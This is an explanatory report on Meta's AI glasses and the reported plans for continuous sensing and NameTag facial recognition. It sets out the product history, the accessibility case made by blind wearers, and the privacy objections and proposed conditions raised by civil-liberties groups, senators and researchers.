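# Meta's reported plans for AI glasses with continuous sensing and facial recognition

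## The glasses and the reports about them

Meta's AI glasses look like ordinary spectacles or sunglasses, but they contain microphones, small speakers, an AI assistant and, in most models, a camera. They work with an app on the wearer's phone. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has sold glasses of this kind since 2021. It makes them with EssilorLuxottica, the Franco-Italian eyewear group behind Ray-Ban and Oakley. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) put sales of the glasses for 2025 at more than 7 million pairs.

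Press reports since 2025 have described two plans that go well beyond what the glasses now do. The first is continuous sensing, reportedly called "super sensing" inside Meta. The glasses would take in images or sound all the time, without a command for each capture, so that the wearer could later ask the assistant about something they saw or heard. The second is facial recognition, software that identifies a person by comparing their face with stored faces. Meta's internal name for this unreleased feature is NameTag.

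The evidence for the facial recognition plan is stronger than the evidence for continuous sensing. Outsiders have run some of the facial recognition code, while most of what the public knows about continuous sensing comes from unnamed sources in press reports.

### What the glasses do today

To take a photo or start a video, the wearer presses a button on the arm of the glasses or says a command beginning with "Hey Meta" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*). The photo or video goes into the gallery, where the wearer can view, keep and share it. A small white light on the front, which Meta calls the capture LED, flashes for a photo and keeps blinking during a video. The light is for bystanders, meaning anyone other than the wearer within range of the glasses' camera or microphones.

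Wearers start a question to the assistant, Meta AI, in much the same way, by saying "Hey Meta" or pressing the action button, which needs a single press on the frames that EssilorLuxottica (2026) announced in March. The answer plays through open-ear speakers. If the question is about something in view, such as a menu in a foreign language, the camera takes a picture for the assistant. That picture is handled differently from an ordinary photo. According to Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions*, Meta says that saved photos and videos stay on the device unless the wearer shares them, whereas contractors may review what a wearer submits to Meta AI.

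Much of the everyday use of the glasses doesn't involve a camera. Meta advertises phone calls, music, podcasts and live translation in 20 languages alongside hands-free photography. In Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026*, the analyst reports wearing a pair with a camera and mostly using it to listen to podcasts.

The glasses need a companion phone app, also named Meta AI, for their main functions. Meta can add or remove software in the app without changing the glasses.

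The camera on the glasses now on sale stays off until the wearer starts it. The closest it comes to running all day is a mode called live AI, in which the wearer starts a session and can ask the assistant about what the camera sees without giving a new command for each question. In September 2025 Meta said such a session could last an hour or two and described all-day AI as a technical challenge it had yet to solve. The battery life of over eight hours that Meta advertises for its newer frames therefore presumably doesn't refer to continuous camera use. The microphones are slightly different, because software must already be listening for "Hey Meta" for a spoken command to work, but detecting that phrase requires much less than following a day's conversation so that the wearer can ask about it in the evening.

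### Detecting a face, recognising one, identifying a stranger

People use "facial recognition" for several things, and the differences matter for almost every claim about NameTag.

Face detection means finding whether a picture contains a face and where it is. A phone camera does this when it draws a square around each person's face to focus on it. Detection doesn't require names or stored faces.

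To recognise a face, software computes a faceprint, a list of numbers derived from the face, and compares it with faceprints it already holds. Two pictures of the same person should give similar faceprints. This is how a photo app finds other pictures of an aunt after its owner labels one. The app can name the aunt because someone told it who she was, but it can't name a waiter in the background whom nobody has labelled.

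Identifying a stranger uses the same kind of comparison, but with faces the user never supplied, such as photographs from public web pages. This is already possible with equipment on sale. According to Biometric Update, two Harvard students in 2024 streamed images from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a computer, ran the faces through the search engine PimEyes, and got names, addresses and telephone numbers from public sources. Meta replied that the same software would work with almost any camera. That is true, though someone holding up a phone is easier to notice than someone wearing glasses.

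Glasses that can name the wearer's aunt could name a stranger with the same software and a larger set of stored faces. Whoever controls that set decides whom the glasses could name. A larger set also gives more chances for a false match, where the software matches one person's face to someone else's.

### The reports, in order

Each entry below ends with the source of the information: Meta itself, code in its app, or people the press did not name.

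- May 2025: The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta was developing a super-sensing mode for future glasses, which would keep the camera and other sensors running for hours, and was working on facial recognition for them. *Reported from unnamed sources.*

- February 2026: The New York Times reported that Meta planned to add facial recognition to its glasses, possibly within the year. The feature would let a wearer identify people and get information about them through the assistant. *Reported from unnamed sources.*

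- 4 June 2026: WIRED reported that the live companion app contained code for NameTag, not yet switched on. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, summarises the findings, among them that core components had been in the app since January, and gives Meta's reply that it was still only exploring the technology. On the same day a security researcher published Buchodi (2026), *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, an account of running the code on a test photo. *Found in code.*

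- By 8 June 2026: Meta took the code out of the app. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*, announced the removal for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had opposed the feature. The software had by then reached 50 million phones, by the figure in Constantin (2026), *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. *Found in code, by its absence.*

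- Early July 2026: Meta announced in a blog post that an update would disable the camera on second-generation glasses when the capture LED had been tampered with. *Confirmed by Meta.*

- Two days after that post: The Financial Times reported that Meta was testing prototype glasses that would collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. Meta's spokesperson declined to comment on internal prototypes. *Reported from unnamed sources.*

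- 13 August 2026: A Meta patent application became public. It covers a system, such as AI glasses, that would use facial recognition to identify people at an event and assemble clips of the evening into a highlight reel, as Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, reported for the news site 404 Media. *Confirmed, in that the filing is Meta's own; it is no announcement of a product.*

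- 23 September 2026: Meta opened Connect, its annual developer conference, with a third generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses and its first models without a camera. *Confirmed by Meta.*

The June findings are the most reliable of the unofficial reports, because they do not depend on trusting a source. Buchodi named the exact version of the app, so anyone with that version could repeat the test. Buchodi reported that the code detected a face, computed a faceprint, searched an index on the phone and, on a match, produced a notification that it had recognised a person, but only after Buchodi fed it a photo directly. The feature did not appear on an ordinary account, and Buchodi did not see Meta send any identities to the phone. The findings are therefore good evidence that Meta had built most of a facial recognition feature, but they provide no evidence that any wearer had used it.

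Nobody outside Meta has published code or hardware for the continuous-sensing prototype that the Financial Times described, and Meta could still change any of its details, including what would be kept and whether the capture LED would be on. The report is more credible because The Information had described something very similar fourteen months earlier, and Meta's reply to the Financial Times story did not deny it. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a spokesperson who pointed to the company's Aria research glasses as a way to help people without capturing photos and videos "the way traditional cameras work". That reads like a defence of the general idea, but it does not confirm the product.

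The patent application is the weakest evidence of what Meta will do, because large companies file for many inventions that they never build. It does show that somebody at Meta had thought through a use for combining facial recognition with repeated filming, which matters because most of the press coverage treats the two plans separately.

### The product line in December 2026

Meta sells its glasses under three brands. Ray-Ban Meta is the oldest, Oakley Meta is for athletes, and a cheaper line carries Meta's own name. Eadicicco (2026), in *Meta is now designing its own, cheaper AI smart glasses*, dates the cheaper line's launch to 23 June. The line launched with three frame styles from $299 in 17 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. A separate model, the Meta Ray-Ban Display, has a small screen in the lens.

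The Connect announcements in September filled in the range at both ends. Horaczek (2026), in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*, lists the American prices. (The VR glasses of that title are a headset due in spring 2027 and have little to do with the matter here.)

| Model | US starting price | On sale | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta Adventurer | $249 | 23 October 2026 | A frame from Meta's own line |
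| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | $349 | 13 October 2026 | Microphones, speakers and assistant, no camera |
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | $449 | September 2026 | Camera model, third generation |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | $799 | Already on sale in the US | Camera model with a screen in the lens |

The third generation is a modest update. According to Techsponential, it adds one microphone, for six in all, and an hour of battery life. Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses* described the changes as mostly cosmetic and the privacy controls as unchanged. Two months later, Bell (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) review*, judged the glasses only slightly better than other recent models and too expensive. The third generation costs $70 more than the second, which started at $379 when Meta launched it in September 2025.

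The camera-free glasses are more relevant to the privacy argument. Techsponential presents them as Meta's answer to a backlash against wearable cameras, but adds that Meta started work on them well before the backlash, apparently to reduce weight and price. At $349, they cost less than the Ray-Ban models with a camera but more than Meta's own-brand camera glasses, so the cheapest pair still has a camera.

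Sales are still growing, though more slowly than in the spring. EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) reports that revenue from AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter. For the third quarter, the company's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports growth of 20% at constant exchange rates. The later figure also includes Nuance Audio, the company's hearing glasses, so the two are not directly comparable, but the Reuters story in KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* also reports that sales of the Ray-Ban smart glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year. EssilorLuxottica's share price had nearly halved from its peak a year before, and analysts attributed the fall partly to investors' worries about privacy and sales in the glasses business. It then jumped 14% in a day on strong sales of ordinary eyewear. Google was due to launch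 glasses with its own assistant, Gemini, by the end of 2026.

Neither all-day continuous sensing nor facial recognition appears to be on sale in any Meta glasses as of early December 2026. No report of a launch or cancellation has surfaced since Connect. The absence of news is fairly weak evidence, and a small trial with selected users could easily escape notice. However, the product coverage also suggests that neither feature has gone on sale. In November it described a minor upgrade, which would be an unlikely description of glasses with a camera that ran all day or the ability to identify people by their faces.

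## The case for glasses that see and remember

Most of the case for continuous sensing and facial recognition consists of predictions about what wearers would gain, but blind and low-vision people already use the current glasses every day. Their experience is the best evidence supporters have.

### An assistant that remembers the day

People rarely know at the time which moments they will later want to recall. They don't usually photograph their keys when putting them down, for example. An assistant that uses its camera only on command will therefore miss most of what the wearer later asks about, however capable it is.

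The Financial Times report on the prototype, as summarised in MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026), mentions help recalling the day as well as answers to single questions. TechRadar's *Meta’s super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works* gives everyday examples. The assistant could tell the wearer whether there was milk in the fridge, remind them to take their keys, recall the birthday present a friend was hoping for, or supply the name of someone they had met before. It could presumably also confirm what two people had agreed in a conversation, which might be the most valuable use at work.

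Meta already advertises its current assistant in similar terms, telling buyers that it helps by "seeing what you see and hearing what you hear". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has long expected wearable AI to replace the smartphone as the main way people use technology, according to *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*, an Associated Press report from the Connect conference (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). In his keynote, he called Muse, Meta's new AI agent, the centrepiece of the company's vision. As well as answering questions, Muse can carry out tasks such as planning a trip, booking a restaurant or ordering groceries. The glasses could help with such tasks, since an agent that orders groceries would do better if it had seen inside the fridge.

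Zuckerberg also made a more political argument at Connect. He said the way to a good future was to "put power in people's hands" and distribute AI widely, with checks and balances, so that a few people do not control it. Applied to glasses, this suggests that people should be free to make and use records of their own days. But those records also cover parts of many other people's days, and those people gain no power from them.

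The usefulness argument holds only if the wearer cannot tell in advance what will matter, the assistant can find the right moment afterwards, and there is no less intrusive way to get most of the benefit.

The example of the keys is enough to establish the first point. The second depends on engineering, and the press reports describe a prototype without giving any results. The task is not trivial, since one photo every five seconds, a plausible rate, comes to 8,640 photos in a twelve-hour day. A confident wrong answer about what a colleague agreed to could also be worse than no answer.

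The third is the weakest. A tracking tag can find the keys, and a shopping list is enough to remember the milk. A person who wants a record of an agreement can ask the other party for permission to record. Deliberate capture can also support more complex uses, such as Meta's own food log. The wearer logs meals with a voice prompt or a quick photo, and over time the assistant gathers enough information to give personal advice about what to eat. Continuous sensing would still help with things nobody thought to note, but that benefit is smaller than the list of examples suggests.

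Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, accepts that some glasses need a camera that is always on but, unlike Meta, doubts that they should be built. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Patel argues that glasses which lay information over the wearer's view must record everything in front of them. He says no chip that fits in the arm of the glasses can process all that, so the images have to go to a cloud server unless the wearer accepts something much bulkier. He concludes that anyone who builds the product will invade people's privacy, "and maybe you shouldn't" build it. Patel was discussing augmented reality, which is more demanding than taking a photo every few seconds, so his technical point may not apply in full to Meta's prototype. His moral point still applies, because a feature can require continuous sensing and not be worth having.

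### What blind wearers already gain

Christiane Möller is the in-house lawyer and deputy managing director of the DBSV, the German federation of blind and partially sighted people, some of whose members have tested the glasses. In *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt*, an interview with Koever (2026), she says that blind people normally miss a lot of ordinary information, such as what a street looks like or whether there is a poster on a wall. The glasses can provide this information, and wearers use them to find a particular staircase in a square or learn a doctor's opening hours. Möller calls this a big step forward in taking part in everyday life.

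She would not, however, use the glasses to read a newspaper, because AI systems tend to interpret and rearrange a text when the listener wants it word for word. When the text is a letter from the bank, she wants to know whether anyone else is reading it. She says blind people may be giving up privacy in exchange for independence, a dilemma she sees with AI products in general, not only Meta's. She has chosen not to own a pair.

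American accounts are more enthusiastic. Techwalla's *Meta Smart Glasses for Blind People Face Serious Privacy Tradeoffs* recounts how Donald Overton, an Army veteran blinded in Iraq, uses the glasses to get through airports and read menus. He says they replaced a backpack full of specialised equipment. Noah Currier, a Marine veteran who can't use his hands, took the first photo of his newborn baby by voice command. Thomas Panek, the blind chief executive of Lighthouse Guild, a charity for people with vision loss, says that besides his white cane and guide dog, he never leaves home without his Meta glasses.

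Nearly all of these witnesses have some connection with Meta. Techwalla points out that the two veterans' stories come from Meta's promotional material. Overton also worked with Meta's wearables team on features for veterans, according to Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026). The same piece announces free glasses for every blind veteran in the United States and names Lighthouse Guild as a partner. The American Council of the Blind, another partner, runs demonstrations and support sessions with a Meta grant, as its *Meta AI Glasses and ACB* openly states.

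A grant doesn't change the fact that a blind man can now read a menu with the glasses. Journalists with no stake in the product have found the same enthusiasm. Song (2025), in *How the low-vision community embraced AI smart glasses*, called the glasses life-altering for blind and low-vision people. Such accounts can't establish how often the glasses make mistakes or how they compare with equipment made for blind people. Techwalla, writing in June 2026, found no independent figures on either point.

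It is also unclear how many wearers benefit in this way. SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026) describes a letter to the Guardian from Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, who reported that most people buying Ray-Ban Meta glasses from him had a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. One customer, who can barely read, has the glasses read him labels and letters. However, an optometrist's customers are more likely than most people to have poor sight, and according to Koever, only a small share of wearers are visually impaired. In August, Meta announced that it would give 15,000 pairs to an Irish sight-loss charity (Moon, *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses*, 2026). That is a large number for Ireland, but about one pair for every 470 sold worldwide in 2025.

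A tool for blind people need not be sold to everyone, but if the glasses themselves were sold only to disabled people, they would probably cost more, and every passer-by would know that the wearer was disabled. SmarterArticles contrasts them with older aids that cost about £4,000 and did less, and mass sales are presumably a large part of why Meta can charge a few hundred dollars. Selling them to everyone has a social drawback too. Brassington wrote that after a week of British headlines about "pervert glasses", his patients had begun to worry that strangers would assume the worst of them.

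But all of these benefits come from glasses that use their cameras when the wearer asks. None of them requires continuous sensing or facial recognition, so the case for recognition has to be made separately.

### "Who's in the room with me?"

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, made this case in a podcast interview in July. He said the top request from blind people was "who's in the room with me? Tell me who's here" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). He said they were asking about people they knew and had no interest in a central database of faces. He described a similar request from a group for veterans with traumatic brain injuries, who often have trouble with memory and want to know who they are talking to and how they know them.

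The argument is about equality. A sighted person who walks into a party can see which friends are there and needs nobody's permission to recognise them, while a blind person has to wait for someone to speak. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see a face clearly but can't tell whose it is. If recognition software only gave these people what everyone else already has, it would be hard to explain why they should do without it.

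The workarounds for forgetting names are awkward. In the personal essay *The AI Whispered Your Name*, Dan (2026) describes relying on a companion who notices the problem and asks the other person who they are. He also relies on conference badges, and appeals to organisers on behalf of people with fading vision or face blindness. A badge does much of what Meta's NameTag feature would do, but the person being named has chosen to wear it.

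According to Bosworth, the veterans with brain injuries also want to know "what's my history with this person?" To answer that, the glasses would need a record of earlier meetings as well as a stored face and name. That record could come from notes the wearer had made or from continuous sensing. Someone with a damaged memory may struggle to make notes, so this is probably the best example of a person who would need both of the features Meta reportedly plans.

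It is uncertain how widespread the demand is, because the claim about the top request rests on Bosworth's word. Disability organisations have taken different positions. The American Council of the Blind promotes the glasses, but its page about them doesn't mention facial recognition. The Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network signed a letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), that urged Meta to abandon the feature. The American Foundation for the Blind has called the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence".

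That last remark appears in *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026), the most developed reply to Bosworth's argument. Ariana Aboulafia leads work on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. She accepts that blind people find the glasses useful and that some already use other apps with facial recognition. But she objects that Meta's feature, as reported, could go much further and name the wearer's connections on Meta's platforms, or even anyone with a public account there. She sees this breadth and a reported plan to launch the feature at a conference for the blind as signs that helping disabled people is not the main purpose.

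Aboulafia also argues that disabled people would face some of the harms. A blind passer-by can't see the capture LED, so has no way of knowing that a camera is on. Disabled people are more likely than others to suffer stalking and violence from a partner, and a device that names people could help a stalker.

In response to the point about breadth, Bosworth says he has a narrow feature in mind. WIRED reports that, in the same interview, he said it would name a person who had introduced themselves to the wearer, or whom the wearer had told the glasses to remember. The Verge's *Meta reportedly wants to add face recognition to smart glasses* describes a similar feature that already exists in glasses from Envision and Solos. They recognise people for blind and low-vision users, but only after the wearer has taken a picture of the person and entered a name in the app.

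The Envision glasses support Bosworth's case, since at least one company thinks blind customers want recognition enough to build it. But they also support Aboulafia's, because they show that a company can meet the need with a small set of faces the wearer has chosen. Even this version has a drawback for strangers, because the software must compute a faceprint and compare it with the stored ones before it can tell that a face is unfamiliar.

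The disability argument is therefore a good argument for a feature that the wearer switches on and fills with people they know. It gives almost no support to naming strangers, and it doesn't show that Meta should offer recognition to all of its customers. The point about price doesn't justify a general release either, because recognition is software that Meta could turn on for the people who need it without making a separate pair of glasses. Deciding who qualifies would be awkward, since few people would want to send Meta proof of a brain injury.

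### Phones, action cameras and rival glasses

Meta's defenders can also argue that it seems unfair to treat AI glasses, which have an outward light, more harshly than phones. Almost everyone carries a phone that can film without one, and society has learned to live with it. Meta (2026) makes the comparison in its July answers to common questions, stating that phones and action cameras have no such light while its glasses have had one "since day one".

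This is broadly right for phones but wrong for action cameras. GoPro's manual lists "All On" as the default for the camera's status lights, including the one on the front. Garmin's *Status LEDs* says that lights on the front of one of its cameras flash red during video, and Insta360's small GO 3 camera also flashes red. In the Japanese version of the answers, published a few days later, Meta claims more carefully that some phones and action cameras lack a light. Meta could have made the better point that owners of the GoPro and the GO 3 can turn the lights off in the settings, whereas the capture LED has no off switch.

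The usual reply is that someone filming with a phone normally has to hold it up and point it, so people nearby can see this and object or move away. Glasses point wherever the wearer looks, and Techwalla notes that several reviewers' friends failed to notice the cameras. A determined person can film secretly with a phone held at waist height, but glasses make secret filming much easier and much more natural-looking.

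The comparison with phones works fairly well for a single photo or a short video, but badly for continuous sensing, because people do not walk around all day holding a phone up in front of them. MacRumors also relays the report that Meta's executives do not want the capture LED to come on during super sensing. If so, the feature would run without the light that Meta cites as the glasses' advantage over phones.

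A related argument is that other companies are building the same things, so Meta would achieve little by holding back. When The Verge asked about facial recognition in February, a Meta spokesperson said that "some products already exist in the market". The Envision glasses are one example, though they do much less than critics fear Meta's glasses would.

Small companies are also working on continuous sensing. In August 2025, Biometric Update reported that the two Harvard students who had identified strangers with Ray-Ban Meta glasses were launching their own product, Halo X, which would listen all the time and have no indicator to warn people. The students promised not to store recordings. According to The Deep View's *How AI could reshape human memory and attention*, the start-up Brilliant Labs is building glasses, also called Halo, around an AI agent for the wearer's long-term memories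 and conversations.

The larger rivals are a weaker precedent. Snap launched glasses in the summer of 2026, and Google has announced its own. Apple's first pair is likely to arrive in 2027 with a camera, microphones and the Siri assistant, according to MacRumors' *Meta Launches Its Own $299 Smart Glasses Ahead of Apple's Debut* (2026). Those features are roughly what Meta sells today, and they do not show that any of these companies will identify faces or record all day.

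A start-up that sells a few thousand pairs of glasses changes little for the average bystander, but Meta sells millions a year. If Meta left out continuous sensing and facial recognition, most people would be much less likely to encounter glasses with them, at least until another company sold as many.

Competition can also push companies to offer more privacy. Android Central's *Why Meta's new smart AI glasses might not be for everyone* mentions that Solos offers a physical cover for the camera. Meta's camera-free Ray-Ban Audio glasses would suit a wearer who mainly wants podcasts and a voice assistant, but they could not help a blind person find a staircase.

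## The case against, and the case for allowing it under conditions

The best-known statement against facial recognition on Meta's glasses is an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg dated 13 April 2026. It focuses on the people a wearer might identify and doesn't mention blind wearers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two of its affiliates led the effort, and the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) published the text.

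Press accounts differ slightly on the number of signers. Quartz wrote of the ACLU and 75 other organisations, but the list has 75 names in all, including the ACLU and ten of its affiliates. At least ten signers are local groups from Massachusetts, so the total is a poor measure of national support. The letter is also easy to confuse with the Consumer Federation of America's *Meta Rayban Letter* (2026), which went out two weeks earlier with 64 signers. More than a dozen groups signed both letters.

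The ACLU letter's main demand is that Meta release no facial recognition on any wearable device. The signers also want Meta to disclose any cases it knows of people using its wearables for stalking, harassment or domestic violence, and any dealings it has had or plans to have with law enforcement, including immigration agencies. The letter mentions super sensing as a further threat, but none of its demands would stop it.

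According to the letter, no design change, opt-out or "incremental safeguards" could resolve the signers' concerns. Two of their demands are hard to reconcile with that. They want Meta to consult affected communities and independent experts before deciding to put biometric identification into consumer devices, and to stop opposing laws that would require explicit consent before a company collects biometric data, such as faceprints. If no safeguard could be enough, the consultation would have no purpose, and a consent law would presumably allow the feature for people who agreed to it. The drafters may have included these demands only as a fallback in case Meta refused the main one, but the letter still leaves a little room for recognition with consent.

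Other groups have taken the same line. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and state enforcers on the day the New York Times reported the plan. EPIC (2026) said the feature "must not be allowed to reach the market". Better evidence of breadth comes from Enough Is Enough, a child-safety group whose president, Donna Rice Hughes, said she rarely agrees with the ACLU but did so here. (Her statement describes the glasses as if they already recognised faces and had yet to go on sale, and neither is true.)

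### The argument from anonymity

An argument about anonymity connects the dangers that make up much of the letter. People in public see each other all day and mostly don't learn each other's names. Easy identification would end that. In the press release from the ACLU of Massachusetts, ACLU lawyer Cody Venzke said, "Your glasses should not know my name." The person being identified has no say in whether the glasses are used, so no setting on the wearer's side can solve the problem.

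One reply is that people in public have always been recognisable. Anyone leaving a clinic might run into a neighbour, and people in a small village have little anonymity to lose. People don't generally think it is wrong for a neighbour to have a good memory for faces.

That reply shows that anonymity is a matter of degree. But a neighbour can recognise only people they have seen before, and those people can usually recognise the neighbour too. One of the letter's examples is an opponent of abortion who stands outside a clinic and identifies everyone coming and going. Such a person might be able to name a few people from memory, but glasses that recognised strangers might let them name most, and the patients would not know who had identified them.

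A defender of the glasses could answer that recognition would become mutual again once most people owned a pair. *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026), an interview study by a French sociologist that the European Data Protection Board commissioned, offers some evidence on this. It finds that the same people are increasingly both observer and observed, but that their mastery of the technology is "profoundly unequal". People in a village recognise each other on more equal terms than that.

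How much anonymity people would lose depends on whose faces the glasses could match. Road to VR's *Meta's Reported Plan to Add Facial Recognition to Smart Glasses* quotes two options from the New York Times story. The narrower option would identify only the wearer's connections on Meta's platforms, leaving strangers about as anonymous as they are now. The broader option would include people with public accounts on a site such as Instagram, and could cover a large share of the people on a city street. The letter's claim that wearers could "surveil and profile every person they encounter" overstates even the broader option, since plenty of people have no public account.

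Strangers are already identifiable, as the two Harvard students showed with PimEyes, but the students had to put the system together themselves. A feature in the companion app would reach people who would never go to that trouble, including people acting on impulse.

The point about consent is harder to dismiss because it also applies to the narrow option. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that Meta can't get consent from everyone whose faceprint the software would have to take. Taking a faceprint differs from remembering a face, which people also do without permission, because a company can keep the faceprint, combine it with other data or lose it in a breach. If the phone deleted a stranger's faceprint within a second, little of that difference would remain, and the objection would mostly be about trust, because the stranger couldn't check that it had been deleted.

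So the letter is right that neither the wearer's settings nor opt-outs can solve the problem. Someone who has never heard of NameTag can't opt out of it, and the software could honour an opt-out only by storing the faceprint of the person who refused. The argument is much weaker against opt-ins. If the glasses could name only people who had agreed to it on their own phones, everyone named would have chosen to be. The glasses would still create a momentary faceprint of everybody else. People who think that is a serious wrong in itself have reason to oppose the feature outright, while others can start discussing the conditions for allowing it.

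### Harms so far, and harms that critics expect

No wearer appears to have used NameTag, so the documented harms come from the glasses' ordinary camera. Most reports of harm concern men who film women without consent and post the videos.

The most systematic evidence is a study by Joanne Gray, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston of the University of Sydney. They collected 350 Instagram videos, posted between September 2023 and March 2026, of unsolicited approaches to women in public or semi-public places. 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* reports that they found the videos by searching for hashtags and keywords common among pickup artists, men who teach and perform ways of picking up women. In a subset of covertly filmed videos, they classed around 60% of the interactions as potential harassment, according to the University of Sydney's *Smart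 glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026). In around 43% of the videos, women faced abusive comments, some revealing personal details.

These percentages describe pickup videos, so we can infer almost nothing from them about the average wearer. The researchers searched for unwanted approaches, which accounts for some of the harassment in their sample. They also kept videos that looked staged, because intent is hard to judge from a clip. They found that more covert filming tended to go with more severe harassment. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that hidden cameras make men behave worse, since men who intend to harass someone may prefer a hidden camera.

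Some women filmed with smart glasses have been harassed as a result. In January the BBC reported that a man had filmed a woman with Meta's glasses and that her phone number appeared with the video. Callers bombarded her for weeks, and men came to her workplace and repeated lines from the video. In October 2025, 404 Media's *Meta's Ray-Ban Glasses Users Film and Harass Massage Parlor Workers* described Instagram accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that posted videos of men asking massage workers for sex. CNN interviewed several women whom men had filmed with smart glasses, and none had seen a flashing light. One, an events organiser filmed on holiday in Malta, said police there and in Britain told her they could do nothing. Instagram and TikTok eventually removed the videos after she reported them.

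At least one case has ended in a conviction. The Independent reports that in January a man in Warrington, in northern England, pleaded guilty to voyeurism after using smart glasses to record sex without the woman's explicit consent. The court fined him £800. The same article describes a woman who spent weeks worrying that someone wearing smart glasses might have filmed her during an intimate treatment. She did not know whether the camera had been on. Glasses can evidently cause distress even when they record nothing, and better storage rules wouldn't prevent that.

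Footage from the glasses may reach data labellers as well as strangers on social media. Swedish journalists reported in March that labellers in Kenya were viewing uncensored footage, some of it sexual. More than 70 people have since sued Meta, alleging that workers it hired to label data for AI saw their intimate images (Cole, 2026, *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*).

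The nickname in that headline had spread widely by July. Fortune (2026) reported that Instagram began a crackdown that month on covert videos from the glasses. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promised to remove harassing pickup videos. Almost a month later, 404 Media's reporter could still easily find pages of them. Gizmodo's *Instagram Is Still Drowned in Creepy Smart Glasses Content* also describes a report that found dozens.

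The ACLU letter says the dangers of facial recognition are "predictable consequences", not hypothetical. They are still predictions, and some are better supported than others.

Harassment is the risk with the most evidence behind it. The men in the Sydney study typically wanted a woman's phone number or Instagram handle, and a woman could at least refuse to give it. Glasses that recognised everyone with a public Instagram account would give the man her handle anyway. A stalker or a violent former partner could use the same feature.

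The evidence for the prediction about immigration agents is more mixed. The letter cites a 2025 report that a Customs and Border Protection agent wore Meta glasses on a raid in Los Angeles, but this doesn't show that agents would use them to identify people. The EFF points out that immigration agents already carry phones with a facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify. Meta's feature would therefore add less to an agent's powers than to a stalker's, although glasses are harder to notice than a phone.

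The letter also warns that facial recognition systems are more likely to misidentify Black and East Asian faces than white ones. A wearer who trusted a false match could confront the wrong person. Greater accuracy would reduce that danger but worsen the loss of anonymity.

None of this evidence bears very directly on continuous sensing. A pickup artist needs a video he can keep and post, and the glasses already let him record one. If continuous sensing never saved footage to the gallery, it would add little to what he can do. It would matter more to people like the woman at the treatment, who would have reason to wonder about every pair of glasses in the room.

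### Recognition and sensing with conditions

A middle position between a ban and no restrictions on Meta would allow facial recognition or continuous sensing under four conditions. The people recognised would have to consent, bystanders would need a signal they could perceive, the data would stay on the wearer's own devices, and outsiders would audit the system. No prominent group appears to have proposed all four together, but several people and companies support some of them.

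Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, came close to supporting conditional use in a letter to Zuckerberg on 17 March. They accepted that facial recognition "may offer real benefits for blind and visually impaired users", but said that Meta's privacy record raised serious questions (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Without offering approval, they asked what Meta would do about consent, biased results, misuse and the storage of faceprints if it released the feature, according to Biometric Update. Wyden and Markey have since become harsher. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks from AI* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that in October they told Meta its existing glasses were "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". They gave the company until 25 November to answer questions, including whether people could have data about themselves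 deleted.

The Sydney researchers want clearer standards of consent and design rules that ensure people know when someone is recording. Digital Watch's *AI smart glasses raise new privacy and safeguarding concerns* mentions another idea, having the glasses themselves mask anyone who hasn't agreed to appear. Masking everyone requires only face detection, but to leave consenting people unmasked, the software has to identify them by comparing every face with a list.

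Google's glasses go on sale on 10 December. When a wearer asks the Gemini assistant about something in view, the glasses redact the faces of people nearby before sending the image. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN report, adds that this doesn't apply to photos and videos that the wearer saves. Google also says it has no plans for facial recognition, now or later. This is a sensible compromise for a wearer who wants help with a menu, and it shows that an assistant can be useful without seeing faces, although such an assistant can't tell a blind wearer who is in the room.

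Opponents of recognition have good reasons to doubt that conditions would be enough. The EFF's point about faceprints applies even if everyone on the wearer's list has consented. Meta could also loosen a condition later with an update to the companion app. That is the best argument for outside audits, which would have to continue after launch because each inspection covers only the software in use at the time. Auditors could check whether the phone deletes strangers' faceprints. Of the four conditions, audits have the fewest named supporters.

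A signal has problems even when people notice it. Juston Payne, a product director at Google, told CNN that an alert about nearby glasses could be "weirdly disempowering", because it leaves a person wondering what to do next. Calli Schroeder of EPIC said that someone might not feel safe asking a stranger to stop recording, and a worker might not want to confront their boss. *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) describes measures some bystanders already take, including using phone apps that detect nearby glasses. These apps have the same limitation.

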